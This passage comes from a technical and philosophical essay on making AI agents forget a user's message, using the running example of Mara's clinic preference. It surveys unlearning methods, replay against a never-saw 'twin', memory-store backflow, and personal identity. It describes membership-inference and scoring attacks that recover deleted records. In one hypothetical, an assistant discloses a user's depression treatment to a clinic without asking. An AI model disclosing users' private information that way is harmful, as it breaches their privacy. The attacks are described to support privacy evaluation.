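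They also object to certificates that cover each published model separately. A provider may keep hidden working data that speeds up later deletions but still depends on message 5, so every published model could leak a little and stay within its limit. If twenty models each leaked independently up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the observer's odds could reach $e^{2}$ to 1, a probability of about 88%.

Their third objection is that definitions based on retraining can also be too strict. A procedure that responds to every request by replacing the model with a fixed, untrained one has deleted the data, yet it fails all of these definitions. This is like wiping all of Mara's memory, which passed the causal standard and failed the counterfactual one. Chourasia and Shah propose a definition close to the causal standard. The updated model must be nearly indistinguishable from the output of some process,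 not necessarily retraining, that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. The provider must not keep any hidden working data. They prove that with adaptive requests, protecting deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones too. They propose training with added noise and, after each deletion, continuing for a few more noisy steps on the remaining data, so that the same noise protects the remaining records and removes the influence of the deleted one.

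### The order of training

Many of the removal methods used on language models are much simpler than any of these. They train the model in reverse on the examples to be forgotten, without using the rest of the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call such methods local and show that their result depends on the order in which the model learned its training data. For a simple linear model, they prove that if two copies learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and then go through the same reverse training, the copies' predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, the copies cannot both match one retrained model. Comparing each copy with a model retrained in that copy's own order would not solve the problem, because the distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the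 gap between the copies keeps growing.

Reverse training eventually ruins any model, so the proof would matter little if the gap appeared only late. Yu and colleagues therefore tested Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each on the same four datasets, moving one dataset, which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, from first place to last. Large differences appeared after one pass of unlearning on that dataset. For the smallest Llama model under plain reverse training, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 7.9 when the refusals had come first and by 0.18 when they had come last. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders.

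Data learned last was usually the slowest to unlearn, although a few Qwen results went the other way. Mara's chats would therefore probably be slower to unlearn if the provider used chats in the final stage of training. The result doesn't apply to SISA or certified removal, because Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the remaining data, prepare for deletion during training or carry a certificate.

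### What carries over to a memory store

Some of this work applies directly to an agent's files, which can be tested with the same twin, comparison of distributions and tolerance $\varepsilon$. Replaying an agent's history also means restarting from a state saved before the record arrived. Small contexts limit a record's influence much as shards do, since a summary written from four messages can only carry the influence of those four.

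The forging argument applies too. Mara's profile line can read the same whether the software kept it or rewrote it from message 3, so only a record of what the software did can show which happened. The counterpart of hidden working data is mem0's history table. Adaptive requests are a worse problem for an agent than for a model, because almost everything a user types is a reaction to what the agent just said. Mara's later messages can therefore keep traces of message 5, just as the deleted number was revealed by who stayed in the database.

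Data is easier to remove from a store that holds only the user's own messages and searches them than from a model's weights. Guo and colleagues make the same point about a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and compares each new case with them. Deleting an example removes it exactly, with almost no computation. This advantage is lost when the store also holds summaries or profiles derived from the messages.

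The Newton step does not transfer to a profile, which has no smooth training error and no minimum to move to. An engineer also can't hide a leftover diagnosis by adding a little noise to a sentence. Differential privacy would defeat the purpose of having a memory. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each message would hold the assistant to the range worked out earlier, so it would keep picking Northgate at least 45.2% of the time after Mara had asked it not to. A model trained on millions of people's data can be useful while learning very little from any one message, but a personal assistant can't.

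### Cleaning the weights and the store together

If message 5 is in both the model's weights and the memory store, removing it from only one may not last. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each can restore what the other lost, and calls this backflow. Suppose the provider removes the depression treatment from the weights but leaves Mara's session summary in the store. The agent retrieves the summary, uses it in a reply and saves the reply, and a later training run may put the information back in the weights. If the provider cleans only the store, the model may produce the fact from its weights in an answer, and the agent may save it as a new memory.

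Synchronized Backflow Unlearning cleans the memory store first. It puts the deleted entries on a blocklist, traces what was derived from them, and removes derived entries that have no other source. Then it adjusts the weights by training the model to answer like a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing, on the examples to be forgotten, and training as usual on the rest. This order keeps the deleted entries from being retrieved while the weights are changing.

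The researchers tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion weights and a store of 2,000 entries, where the task was to forget 100 exam questions. They measured accuracy and ran a membership test, which uses the model's errors to predict whether a question was in its training data. A score of 0.5 on that test is no better than guessing.

| Version | Accuracy on the forgotten questions | Accuracy on test questions | Membership test |
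|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the store gave the best results, but most of the improvement came from changing the weights, and the further gain from cleaning the store is modest for an experiment repeated three times. A separate test gave a clearer result. Deleting stored medical questions reduced the share of searches that found them from 100% to 0%.

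None of this certifies removal. Low accuracy on the forgotten questions doesn't meet the counterfactual standard either, because a model that had never seen an exam question might still answer it from general medical knowledge, which a copy with random weights could not do. Wang and colleagues come closer to that standard on a second exam, where an agent whose store they had rebuilt without the questions scored 72.0% on them and their method scored 71.3%. But the rebuilt agent kept its old weights, and they report identical figures for their method with forget sets of 100 and 1,000 questions, so it is hard to know what they compared.

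Deletion from the memory store also has gaps. As they describe the process, an entry derived from both deleted and surviving sources can stay, so Mara's summary might survive because it also mentions her work stress. Ameur and colleagues' rule would require deleting it. The blocklist and the deletion log are also traces that a twin system that never saw the memory would not have.

### Where language models stand

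Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, review research up to late August 2026. Most of the further-training methods they cover minimise a weighted sum, with one term for forgetting the target and another for keeping performance on everything else. A low total shows that the model does well on those measures, but it puts no limit on how far the model is from a retrained one. Xu, Du and colleagues also point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts can't establish exact unlearning.

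Every formula so far assumes that the provider can identify the record $x$ in the training data. But a user may ask a model to forget a fact, such as that she was treated for depression, and the model may have learned that fact from several documents that nobody can list. In that case there is no obvious dataset $D \setminus x$ to retrain on.

Proven guarantees exist mostly for linear models, systems built in shards from the start, and training with carefully controlled noise. Removal methods for large language models are evaluated mostly by tests rather than proofs. Xu, Du and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone can't show that information is gone from an agent's other stored state, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

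For message 5, the strongest claim a provider could realistically make about the weights is that it left the chat out of the training data for its next model and has retired the old one. Companies replace their models often, so this may require little more than waiting. Retraining this way counts as exact removal only if the new model starts from fresh weights and is not trained on text the old model generated. Mara's message remains in the old model until that model is retired.

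## Comparing an agent with one that never saw the record

Rerunning one user's assistant without one message is far cheaper than retraining a model. It usually takes seconds or minutes, because the weights stay as they are and only the conversation has to run again. A tester can therefore check the counterfactual standard on an agent directly:

1. Restore a copy of the agent as it was just before the record arrived, and run the rest of the history on it without the record. This copy becomes the never-saw twin.
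2. Do the same again to get another twin.
3. Give the cleaned agent and both twins the same questions and tasks, and compare what they say and do. With enough access, compare their files and internal numbers too.
4. Report the gap between the cleaned agent and a twin next to the gap between the two twins, which is how far agents differ by chance when neither saw the record.

### Building the twin

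Except for the record, the twin must match the agent in everything, including weights, standing instructions, tools, memory software and the date. If the provider upgraded its model between message 5 and the test, a twin running on the new weights would differ from Mara's assistant for reasons unrelated to Northgate.

Leaving out message 5 also creates a gap, since message 6 replies to it. Saleh and colleagues fill the gap with a neutral message, then delete that message from the twin just as they delete the secret from the agent. The two histories stay the same length, but the twin has now had a message deleted too. A leftover note such as "the user deleted one message" would appear in both, so the comparison would not reveal it.

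In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removes the user's message together with the assistant's reply. In one example, a user reports buying a fourth bicycle and the assistant congratulates them on having four, so keeping the reply would keep the fact. For Mara, removing both messages 5 and 6 seems better, because the twin then holds no trace of the record or its deletion.

Careless scoring can hide a difference between the two agents. In the benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, the original instructions told the model to put its answer in one part of a structured reply, but the scoring program read another part. Replies containing the correct secret could therefore count as failures, making an agent that leaks the record look the same as one that never saw it. The researchers found the mismatch because they had kept the raw replies.

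### How much two twins differ

Suppose Mara's twin picks Northgate half the time. If a tester asks two copies of the twin to choose 20 times each, one might pick Northgate 8 times and the other 12, and differences of three or four are common. So if a cleaned assistant picks it 8 times in 20, that is no sign that it remembers message 5.

Yao and colleagues measured this floor for every test they used. They put each question to agents that had never seen the secret and dropped any question that seemed to reveal it anyway. They also dropped a language-model judge because it flagged leaks in 34% of the cases where the agent had nothing to leak.

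The researchers compared agents under random sampling in two ways. In one, the cleaned agent and its twin drew the same random numbers, so agents in the same state would write identical text. Replay, the method the researchers propose, matched the twin word for word in all 450 draws. In the other, each agent drew its own random numbers, and the researchers tested whether the cleaned agent was further from the twin than two runs of the twin were from each other. They used four measures of distance, based on tool use and wording, and detected no extra distance for replay. The test was able to detect a difference, since it flagged another remedy, which deleted the secret's text from the transcript and rebuilt the agent's state from what was left.

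### Replay and its cost

Yao and colleagues treat an agent as a program that moves from one state to the next. Let $S_t$ be its complete running state after step $t$, including its context, its working memory and the key-value cache, and let $o_t$ be what it receives at that step, such as a user's message or a tool's result:

$$S_t = F(S_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

The record arrives at step $\tau$. The twin, whose states are $S_t^{*}$, receives the same inputs except that $o_\tau$ lacks the record. Both agents start from the same state and receive the same inputs before step $\tau$, so $S_t = S_t^{*}$ for every $t < \tau$. The software can therefore reuse the original run's states for those steps.

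From step $\tau$ on, every new state depends on the previous one, so the record may have affected all of them. Unless the software can determine which parts of a state the model used, it has to treat everything produced from then on as tainted. The fresh context in Mara's second session doesn't help, because the software adds the profile line about avoiding Northgate to every new conversation.

Replay restores the state from step $\tau - 1$ and runs the remaining steps with the record left out. The researchers prove that the result is exactly the twin's state under three assumptions:

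- The agent's choices are deterministic, or the replay uses the same random numbers as the twin.
- The later inputs are the ones the twin would have received.
- The agent has taken no irreversible action in the outside world since the record arrived.

The proof is by induction. The restored state equals the twin's at step $\tau - 1$. If the two states are equal before a step, and the inputs and random numbers are also equal, the same program produces equal states after it. The states are therefore equal through the final step $T$.

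Replay therefore runs $T - \tau + 1$ steps. If each of Mara's 12 messages counts as a step, $T$ is 12 and $\tau$ is 5, so replay takes 8 steps, compared with 12 for starting again. Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can always do better if it can only read stored states or run the agent forward. In the worst case, the record has changed every state from step 5 on, so none of those stored states belongs to the twin, and a method can reach the twin's final state only by computing the missing states one after another.

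The length of a replay depends on how much has happened since the record. If Mara had asked at message 6, replay would have taken 2 steps; at message 5,000, it would have taken 4,996. A complete lineage can make many of those steps much faster, because a reply written with nothing tainted in its context can be copied and read back in instead of written again by the model.

The software also has to avoid repeating actions. When replay reaches message 12, the assistant will try to book a check-up, and Mara could end up with two appointments. Yao and colleagues prevent this by simulating tools that take real actions during replay.

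### Testing the remedies

The researchers converted three public test collections into 280 short episodes. The 100 episodes from LongMemEval contained facts from a user's memory. Another 100 came from ToolSandbox, which tests how agents use tools, and contained identifiers returned by a tool. The other 80 came from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, and were set in workplaces, banking and travel. In each episode the agent received a secret and used it at least once, in an answer and sometimes also in a summary or a plan. The researchers then applied a remedy and gave the agent a task that usually invited it to use the secret, such as booking an appointment near the user's home.

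Each remedy started from the same contaminated state of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The secret counted as leaked if it appeared in the answer, in an instruction to a tool or in something the agent saved. The researchers also measured how much the agent's choice of tool and its instructions to that tool differed from the twin's, with zero meaning no difference.

| Remedy | Leaks, LongMemEval | Leaks, ToolSandbox | Leaks, AgentDojo | Distance from the twin's actions | Tokens recomputed |
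|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the saved record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the original, keep what came from it | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the original and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Strike out the secret's text and rebuild | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
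| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 133 |
| Start again without the record (the twin) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the saved record left every figure unchanged. The instruction to forget appeared to work perfectly on AgentDojo only because the task there never required the secret. In all 30 episodes tested from each collection, at least one of six questions drew out the secret. Asking "what were you told to forget?" alone drew it out in 87% to 100% of episodes.

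Removing everything derived from the record stopped the leaks, but the agent still acted differently from the twin. The twin had summaries and plans written without the secret, while this agent had none. In Mara's case, the same removal would delete the session summary that mentions her work stress.

Deleting only the secret's own entries from the key-value cache still let the secret leak in up to 93% of episodes. It also moved the agent's actions further from the twin's, to a distance of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for no remedy in that test. Removing entries from the middle of the cache impairs the model's processing of the rest.

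Striking out the text stopped the leaks but left the agent's actions as far from the twin's as they were with no intervention. The experiment with a withdrawn preference suggests why. Agents whose transcript no longer contained the exact wording still avoided the provider in every episode, as did agents that had only been told to forget, while the twin avoided it in 32%. When the researchers also removed the provider's name, the rate fell to 35%. Removing text can work, but only if the operator knows every word that carries the preference and removes it from every summary, and few operators could list all those words for "prefers other clinics".

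Replay matched the twin in all of these tests because both run the same program on the same inputs, so the experiment mainly shows that the software does what the proof requires. Replay recomputed 9.3 times fewer tokens than restarting without a cache, but that overstates the savings. Restarting with an ordinary cache, which any provider would have, needed only 202 tokens, so replay saved about a third. That saving depended on half of the later turns being unrelated to the secret, and on labels identifying those turns. When every later turn depended on the secret, replay needed as many tokens as the cached restart.

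The main findings held on Qwen and Mistral models of similar size. The episodes ran for only about a dozen turns after the secret, and nobody has shown how well replay works over a year of conversation.

### A learned shortcut

Providers have a reason to avoid recomputing everything after the record, since a short message can sit at the start of a very long context. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on to a language model that replaces the record's entries in the key-value cache and leaves the rest of the cache alone. The later entries still carry the record's influence, but the new ones steer the model to write as if the record had never been there. Training adjusts the add-on until the model writes the same text from the edited cache as it does from a context without the record.

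On a controlled test with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the add-on performed almost as well as full recomputation. From the shortest context to the longest, the add-on's running time rose by about 30%, while full recomputation's rose 17.6-fold. On unfamiliar tasks, such as answering questions about long documents after a false fact had been removed, the add-on was 2.9 to 10.7 times faster than recomputation but somewhat less accurate.

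An agent repaired this way can give the same answers as one that never saw the record, but its internal state will differ because most of its cache still comes from a history that included the record. Li and colleagues aim to match a clean model's behaviour only on replies that the clean model would be likely to give. That aim doesn't cover attackers who look for unlikely replies or copy the cache.

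### Subtracting a record from a running state

An operator can restore an ordinary key-value cache to its state before message 5 by cutting it off at that point. Kimi Linear, the model in the scoring attack described earlier, keeps much of its memory of a conversation in a running state that every new token changes, so the message has no entries there to cut. Ramesh asked whether an operator could save the change the record made to this state when the model first read it (the record's footprint) and subtract it later.

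A one-number state shows why this can fail. Suppose the state is 2 just after the record arrives and would have been 1 without it, so the footprint is 1. The model then reads another message, and how it updates its state depends on what it has already read. It adds 1 if the record is in its state and 0 if it isn't, so the states end at 3 and 1. Subtracting the footprint from 3 leaves 2, but the twin is at 1. In Mara's case, message 11 asks for a check-up, and a model that has just read about Northgate updates its state differently in response to that request than one that hasn't.

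Ramesh proves that subtraction reaches the twin's state only if all these later differences cancel out, and checking whether they do requires running the twin. In the measurements, they rarely cancelled. After 4,096 more tokens, the record still changed the state by 4.5% of the state's size. Subtracting the original footprint left an error of 27.5%, about six times the error from doing nothing. Adjusting the footprint for every later update before subtracting it left an error of 4.4%, barely better than doing nothing.

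In the 40 conversations used for the scoring attack, the assistant still returned 33 of the deleted codes after being told to forget them. Hiding the record's entries from the attention layers stopped the direct answers but not the attack. At a fixed threshold, the attack flagged 12 of the 40 edited conversations and 3 of the 40 that had never held the record. Only the excess over those 3 false alarms counts against the remedy. Hiding the entries and subtracting the adjusted footprint reduced the number of edited conversations flagged to 3 and the AUC from 0.740 to 0.519, but the state still didn't match that of an agent that had never seen the record.

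Replay matched exactly on all 94 blocks of numbers in each of the 80 conversations, and on the model's scores for every possible next word. A twin built separately from scratch also matched exactly, so the noise floor was zero. Exact agreement is possible when the hardware, arithmetic and processing order all stay the same, which a busy commercial service may not guarantee.

Replay has to start from a saved state. In a conversation of 128 records, saving a state before every record took 5.22 gigabytes, and replay took 3.49 seconds on average. Ramesh estimates that keeping every sixteenth state would cut the storage to 0.36 gigabytes and lengthen the average replay to 3.89 seconds. The states saved after message 5 were influenced by it, so the operator has to delete them after the replay.

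Mara may ask her assistant to forget something else next month, so a method also has to work when used repeatedly. For each of six pairs of records, Ramesh deleted one record, added a new one, then deleted the other, and repeated the test with the deletion order reversed. After every change, the state matched a twin built fresh from the surviving records.

### An edit that passed its own check

In the bicycle study, Ramesh added a part to Google's open model Gemma 3 that labels each row of the model's stored keys and values with the exchange that produced it. It also gives each row a weight, calculated from all the rows together, and ignores rows whose weight is zero. To delete an exchange, the software drops its rows and recalculates the weights for the rest.

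The edit can be compared with two references. A local check independently recalculates the weights on the same surviving rows, to confirm that the software made the edit correctly. A rebuild, called the twin, runs the model again on the conversation without the exchange, which produces new rows as well as new weights. In tests on the version with 4 billion weights, the distance between the probabilities predicted after the edit and those from the local check was at most $6.48 \times 10^{-11}$, where zero means they are identical. The tolerance set in advance was $10^{-6}$.

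On ten longer conversations, the distance between the edit and the rebuild was 2.15 on the same scale. The surviving rows came from a model that had already read the deleted exchange, and dropping the exchange's own rows doesn't change them. The edit also overcorrected, leaving the deleted answer almost six times less likely than in the rebuild. Someone with a clean copy of the model could treat an oddly improbable answer as a clue.

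In a separate test of 96 conversations, the edited model gave the deleted answer in 15, the rebuild in 13 and a model that had only been told to forget in 54. The rebuild could give an answer it had never seen because the remaining text sometimes supported it, or because the model guessed. One user had said that a small screwdriver was missing and later mentioned having a spare. Ramesh deleted the later remark and asked whether the user had a spare screwdriver, in three versions of the conversation. The edited model said yes in all three and the rebuild in two. Without the rebuild for comparison, a tester would have counted three leaks, but only one of those answers differed from the rebuild's.

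Ramesh tested an attack that tries to tell whether a record was ever stored. Pooling the scores from 16 records gave an AUC of 0.517, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, but scoring each record separately gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.73. The attack's scores may run higher for some records than for others, so pooling them can hide a difference that shows up within each record. A provider that reports only an average over many users could unintentionally hide the same difference.

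In Mara's case, the equivalent of the local check is a log showing that the software deleted the entry for message 5 and updated the search index correctly. The log doesn't show what happened to the profile line.

### Which twin

"The same history without the record" could mean three different histories. Ramesh keeps every later message as recorded, while Yao and colleagues have the agent write its own turns again. Garg and colleagues allow for other people acting differently, since their definition treats those people as programs that respond to whatever they receive.

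| | Keep the transcript | Rerun the assistant | Imagine people acting differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 6, which repeats the reason | Stays | Goes, or the twin writes a new one | Same as rerunning |
| Mara's messages 7, 9 and 11 | As typed | As typed | Might be different, or never sent |
| Message 12, which reports the booking | Eastfield | Either clinic, half the time each | Unknown |
| Mara's request to forget | Left out | Left out | Never made |

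Keeping the transcript makes the twin easy to build and the comparison exact, which suits an engineer checking whether an edit to the running state worked. It is a weak test of privacy, because this twin still reads Mara's reason in message 6. Ramesh points out that someone has to identify later copies like this one as part of the deletion request. Mara's request would have to cover messages 5, 6 and 12, the summary, the profile line and the saved fact.

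Rerunning the assistant removes those copies without anyone having to list them, but Mara's own messages may no longer fit the assistant's new replies. If message 7 said "thanks for being understanding about the clinic", Mara would be thanking the twin for something it never did, and the twin could guess that a clinic was a sensitive subject. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover messages the human would have written differently.

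It is even harder to say what Mara would have done. If the assistant had never promised to leave Northgate out, she might have used message 11 to name the clinic she wanted, or booked by phone. A tester can't rerun the conversation with the real Mara. A simulated user could replace her, but the result would then depend on how the simulation behaves.

The appointment violates one of the assumptions behind replay, because the assistant has already acted in the outside world. If the software reruns steps 5 to 12 with the booking simulated, half the time the new assistant will remember booking Northgate while Mara's real appointment is at Eastfield. The software could cancel the real appointment and book the clinic the twin chose, but this might send her to the one she wanted to avoid. She probably doesn't want to go that far, although the counterfactual standard implies it if she really wants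 the preference erased.

It is more sensible to treat the Eastfield booking as a fact about the world and give it to the twin as an input, just as Cohen and colleagues take other people's messages as given. The twin then knows that an appointment exists but has no record of why. The booking is still some evidence that Mara objected to Northgate. If the assistant always chose Eastfield after message 5, and a twin would choose it half the time, then someone who began with even odds on the objection would put its probability at two thirds after seeing the appointment. This doesn't count as a failure in the comparison, because the twin has the same appointment.

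Since the twin never receives the request to forget, an assistant that meets the standard has no record of the request or of anything to delete. If Mara asks next week, "Did you delete what I told you?", the assistant can't say yes. Any confirmation has to come from a log the agent can't access, and if the standard covered every file the provider holds, keeping that log would violate it.

For a claim made to a user, rerunning the assistant while keeping the user's messages and any real actions fixed seems the best of these options. It removes what the agent wrote because of the record without guessing how people would have acted. A provider should state which history it uses, because "matches an agent that never saw the message" can describe an assistant that still has message 6.

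### No difference found, and no difference

Suppose the cleaned assistant and its twin each choose a clinic 60 times, and each picks Northgate 30 times. With so few choices, their true rates could still plausibly differ by up to 18 percentage points. Finding no significant difference is therefore much weaker than showing that the agents are alike.

To show that the two agents are alike, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ used earlier allowed Mara's assistant to differ from its twin by up to 4.8 points in either direction. Ruling out a larger gap with 95% confidence would take about 830 choices from each agent, even if their observed rates were equal, and the result would apply only to that one question.

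Neither of the studies that compared answers statistically tested for equivalence with a margin set beforehand. Yao and colleagues say that their failure to find a difference doesn't prove equivalence, and leave a proper test to future work. In Ramesh's Gemma study, the edited model revealed the deleted answer 2.1 percentage points more often than the rebuild, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 5.2 points. The edit would have passed with a margin of 10 points and narrowly failed with a margin of 5, but the test is valid only if the margin is chosen before seeing the result.

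Comparing internal states avoids much of this difficulty because matching states guarantee matching replies, so the tester doesn't need to sample any. But the result covers only the numbers compared. In the Kimi Linear study, these were the model's active memory and its scores for the next word, not logs, backups or earlier copies of the conversation. Even a perfect score on 80 conversations is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.6% on similar ones.

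To build the twin, an auditor needs the provider's weights, software and saved states, as well as the full log of Mara's messages, and an outside auditor will rarely have that access. The log must include message 5, which Mara wants erased, because the auditor has to know which message to leave out. The provider therefore has to keep message 5 until the twin is ready, then delete it, the auditor's copy and every state saved after the message arrived.

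## What claims about an agent's identity require

Suppose an auditor compares Mara's assistant with its twin and finds no difference. The provider then tells Mara four things: the assistant has forgotten message 5, it is still the same assistant, it is back to how it was before she sent the message, and it is no longer answerable for anything it did because of the message. The last claim matters most if the assistant did harm, so suppose that when it booked Eastfield, it also told the clinic, without asking Mara, that she was avoiding Northgate because of her depression treatment.

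All four claims are partly about the past, but a comparison with the twin covers only the present. The twin never received message 5, so it can't have forgotten that message, and it never told Eastfield anything. If the cleaned assistant has forgotten the message and its files are identical to the twin's, the difference between them must lie in their histories.

The word "same" also has two meanings. Two new phones of one model are alike in every way a buyer could check, but dropping one doesn't break the other. Philosophers call the phones qualitatively the same but numerically different. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke writes that a thing in one place is itself and not another thing elsewhere, "how like and undistinguishable soever" the two may be. The counterfactual standard is about qualitative sameness. For the assistant that greets Mara tomorrow to be the one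 she talked to last week, the two must be numerically the same, which on most theories depends on how tomorrow's assistant came about.

### Whether the agent has forgotten

The causal theory of remembering, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in *Remembering* (1966), is more exact than everyday speech, in which people often say they have forgotten something that is only out of reach for the moment. On their account, someone remembers an event if she represents it fairly accurately, she experienced it at the time, and the experience left a lasting state in her, called a memory trace, that now helps to produce the representation. In one of their examples, a painter believes he is inventing a farmyard scene, but his parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. He remembers the farmyard, although he would deny it.

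An assistant could be in the painter's position. If Mara asked it for a short story about a nervous patient, it might write her own history into the story, even after answering "I don't know" to every direct question about her health. A provider that says the assistant has forgotten should therefore mean that no cue, however indirect, brings the content back. This is the accessibility standard, where the observer is anyone who can prompt the agent and the object is everything the agent can read. The company could keep Mara's message in an offline backup and still meet this standard, because the agent can't read the backup.

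The causal theory also explains why testers need accounts that never held the record. If the twin guesses that Mara was treated for depression, it isn't remembering, because nothing she told it caused the guess. An assistant that learns of the treatment again from Eastfield's confirmation email isn't remembering either, because its knowledge comes from the email and not from message 5.

Martin and Deutscher also required the trace to be a structural analogue of the event, with parts that correspond to parts of what happened, as the groove in a vinyl record corresponds to the sound. Deutscher's encyclopedia entry *Memory* (2017) describes the view that people remember an event only to the extent that they retain such an analogue of some aspect of it, and otherwise imagine or infer it. Northgate's rating of 0.2 is not a memory of message 5 by this test, because nothing in the number corresponds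 to the doctors, the illness or the treatment. The profile line "Looking for a clinic other than Northgate" keeps one aspect of the message, so an assistant that has only this line remembers the preference but has forgotten the reason.

An agent can therefore have forgotten something without meeting the causal standard. A person can forget a childhood fall and still avoid ledges because of it. If the assistant kept only the rating, Mara could fairly complain that her message still influenced it, but she would be wrong to say that it remembered the message.

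An operator who checks for traces assumes that memories need them. Bertrand Russell suggested that a past experience might directly cause a recollection years later, with no trace linking the two. If he was right, an operator could empty every store and the agent might still recall the record. Bernecker argues against Russell that any analysis of memory needs traces, and engineers assume this when they list the places where a copy could be.

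Traces in a trained model are harder to deal with. Bernecker's later account, in a 2010 book, dropped the structural analogue and treated traces as distributed, so one set of connections can hold many memories. Robins objects in *Representing the past* that distributed traces give no way to follow the causal history of a single memory, which the causal theory needs. If a model trained on Mara's first session later generated the statement that Northgate treats depression, nobody could point to the part of the model that came from Mara. It may be impossible to tell whether such a model remembers her message or has only learned something about clinics.

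### What links an earlier agent to a later one

Locke held that a person extends back as far as her consciousness of past actions does, so if a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be the prince. On this theory, if message 5 and everything that repeats it were deleted, the assistant Mara talks to tomorrow would not be the one that read about her treatment, because it would not remember doing so.

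Thomas Reid replied to Locke in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) with a story about a man who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard as a young officer, and became a general in old age. The young officer remembered the flogging. The general remembered taking the standard but had completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the young officer, and the young officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction.

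This problem arises in agents with long memories even when no one asks for a deletion. Mara's assistant might read message 5 in March and summarize it, then write new notes from the summary in June. By December it might hold only notes written from the June ones, with no mention of the treatment. If Locke were right, the December assistant would be the same agent as the June assistant, and the June assistant would be the same agent as the March one, but the December assistant would not be the same agent as the March one.

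Locke's theory also has a problem with circularity, which Joseph Butler raised in the eighteenth century. Someone who vividly pictures Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo doesn't remember it, because he never experienced it. But if a memory has to be of the person's own experience, the concept of memory already presupposes personal identity and can't be used to explain it. Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, avoids this with quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have belonged to somebody else. As Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, defines it, a person quasi-remembers an experience if she has a belief about it that seems like a memory, someone did have the experience, and her belief depends on it in the way that memories do. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, explains that a person with a quasi-memory of doing something can infer that somebody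 did it, but whether it was her is a further question.

For people this is mostly a thought experiment, but several AI agents can easily share a memory store. Suppose the provider gives Mara a second assistant for travel, which reads the same files and finds the note "Told Eastfield about the Northgate treatment". The note is accurate, but the travel assistant would be wrong to conclude that it had told Eastfield itself. Shoemaker argues that people can't make this mistake when they accurately remember an action from the inside. Morgan denies that anyone could stand in a memory-like relation to another person's past. Someone who agreed could say that the travel assistant is just reading another agent's diary. But Mara's first assistant also learns about its past by reading notes, so it too would just be reading a diary.

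Parfit used quasi-memory to repair Locke's theory. He distinguished connectedness (direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention) from continuity (overlapping chains of these links). *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) treats continuity as all-or-nothing and connectedness as a matter of degree. The general is continuous with the boy through the young officer, although he has lost one direct link to the boy.

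The links need not be memories. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, cite the philosopher Eric Olson's example of a person who has forgotten her childhood fear of heights but still avoids ledges because of it, which connects her to the child. Likewise, Northgate's rating of 0.2 links the assistant to the one that read message 5. An engineer who resets the rating to meet the causal standard also removes this link.

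In *Reasons and persons* (1984), Parfit counts two stages of a life as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. He defines continuity as overlapping chains of strong connections. Most deletions remove only a tiny share of an agent's memories. If Mara's assistant holds 400 memories and the provider deletes 5, it keeps almost 99% of them. But when Ameur and colleagues deleted everything that might have come from 1% of the turns, an agent that summarised whole sessions lost most of its memories. If those memories were its only links to the past, the chain would break on the day of the deletion.

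The agent also keeps its weights, and with them its skills and manner. But these can't make it Mara's assistant in particular, because millions of other people's assistants use the same weights. Its memory store holds most of what it shares with its own past and with no other assistant.

No erasure standard can establish that the assistant is still the same one, because that depends on which links survive, and the standards cover only what has been removed.

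### Deletion, replay and rollback

When a provider says that an assistant is back to the way it was before a message, it may mean that it rolled back to a checkpoint, loading a state saved just before the message and stopping there, or that it used replay. Rolling back gives Mara the assistant as it was after message 4, and replay gives her the assistant she would have by now if she had never sent message 5.

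| What the provider does | Message 5 still shapes its choices | Links to the assistant that booked Eastfield | Matches the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the texts that name the treatment | Yes | Almost all of them | No |
| Deletes everything derived from message 5 and rewrites the summary | No, if the lineage is complete | Only memories written without message 5 in view | Roughly |
| Replays the history without message 5 | No | Only their shared past, up to message 4 | Yes |
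| Rolls back to message 4 | No | Only their shared past, up to message 4 | No, because the twin has Mara's later messages |

Like wiping all memory, rolling an agent back to a saved state meets the causal standard but fails the counterfactual one. The assistant would also lose its record of the check-up it had booked and might book another. Showing that an agent is back to what it was requires comparing it with the saved state. The twin is the wrong comparison unless nothing else has happened since that state was saved.

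The table also shows a conflict between the provider's claims. The more completely the provider removes message 5, the fewer links remain to the assistant Mara has been talking to since. If the lineage is very broad, deletion comes close to replay, because Mara's later messages may be almost all that survives from that period.

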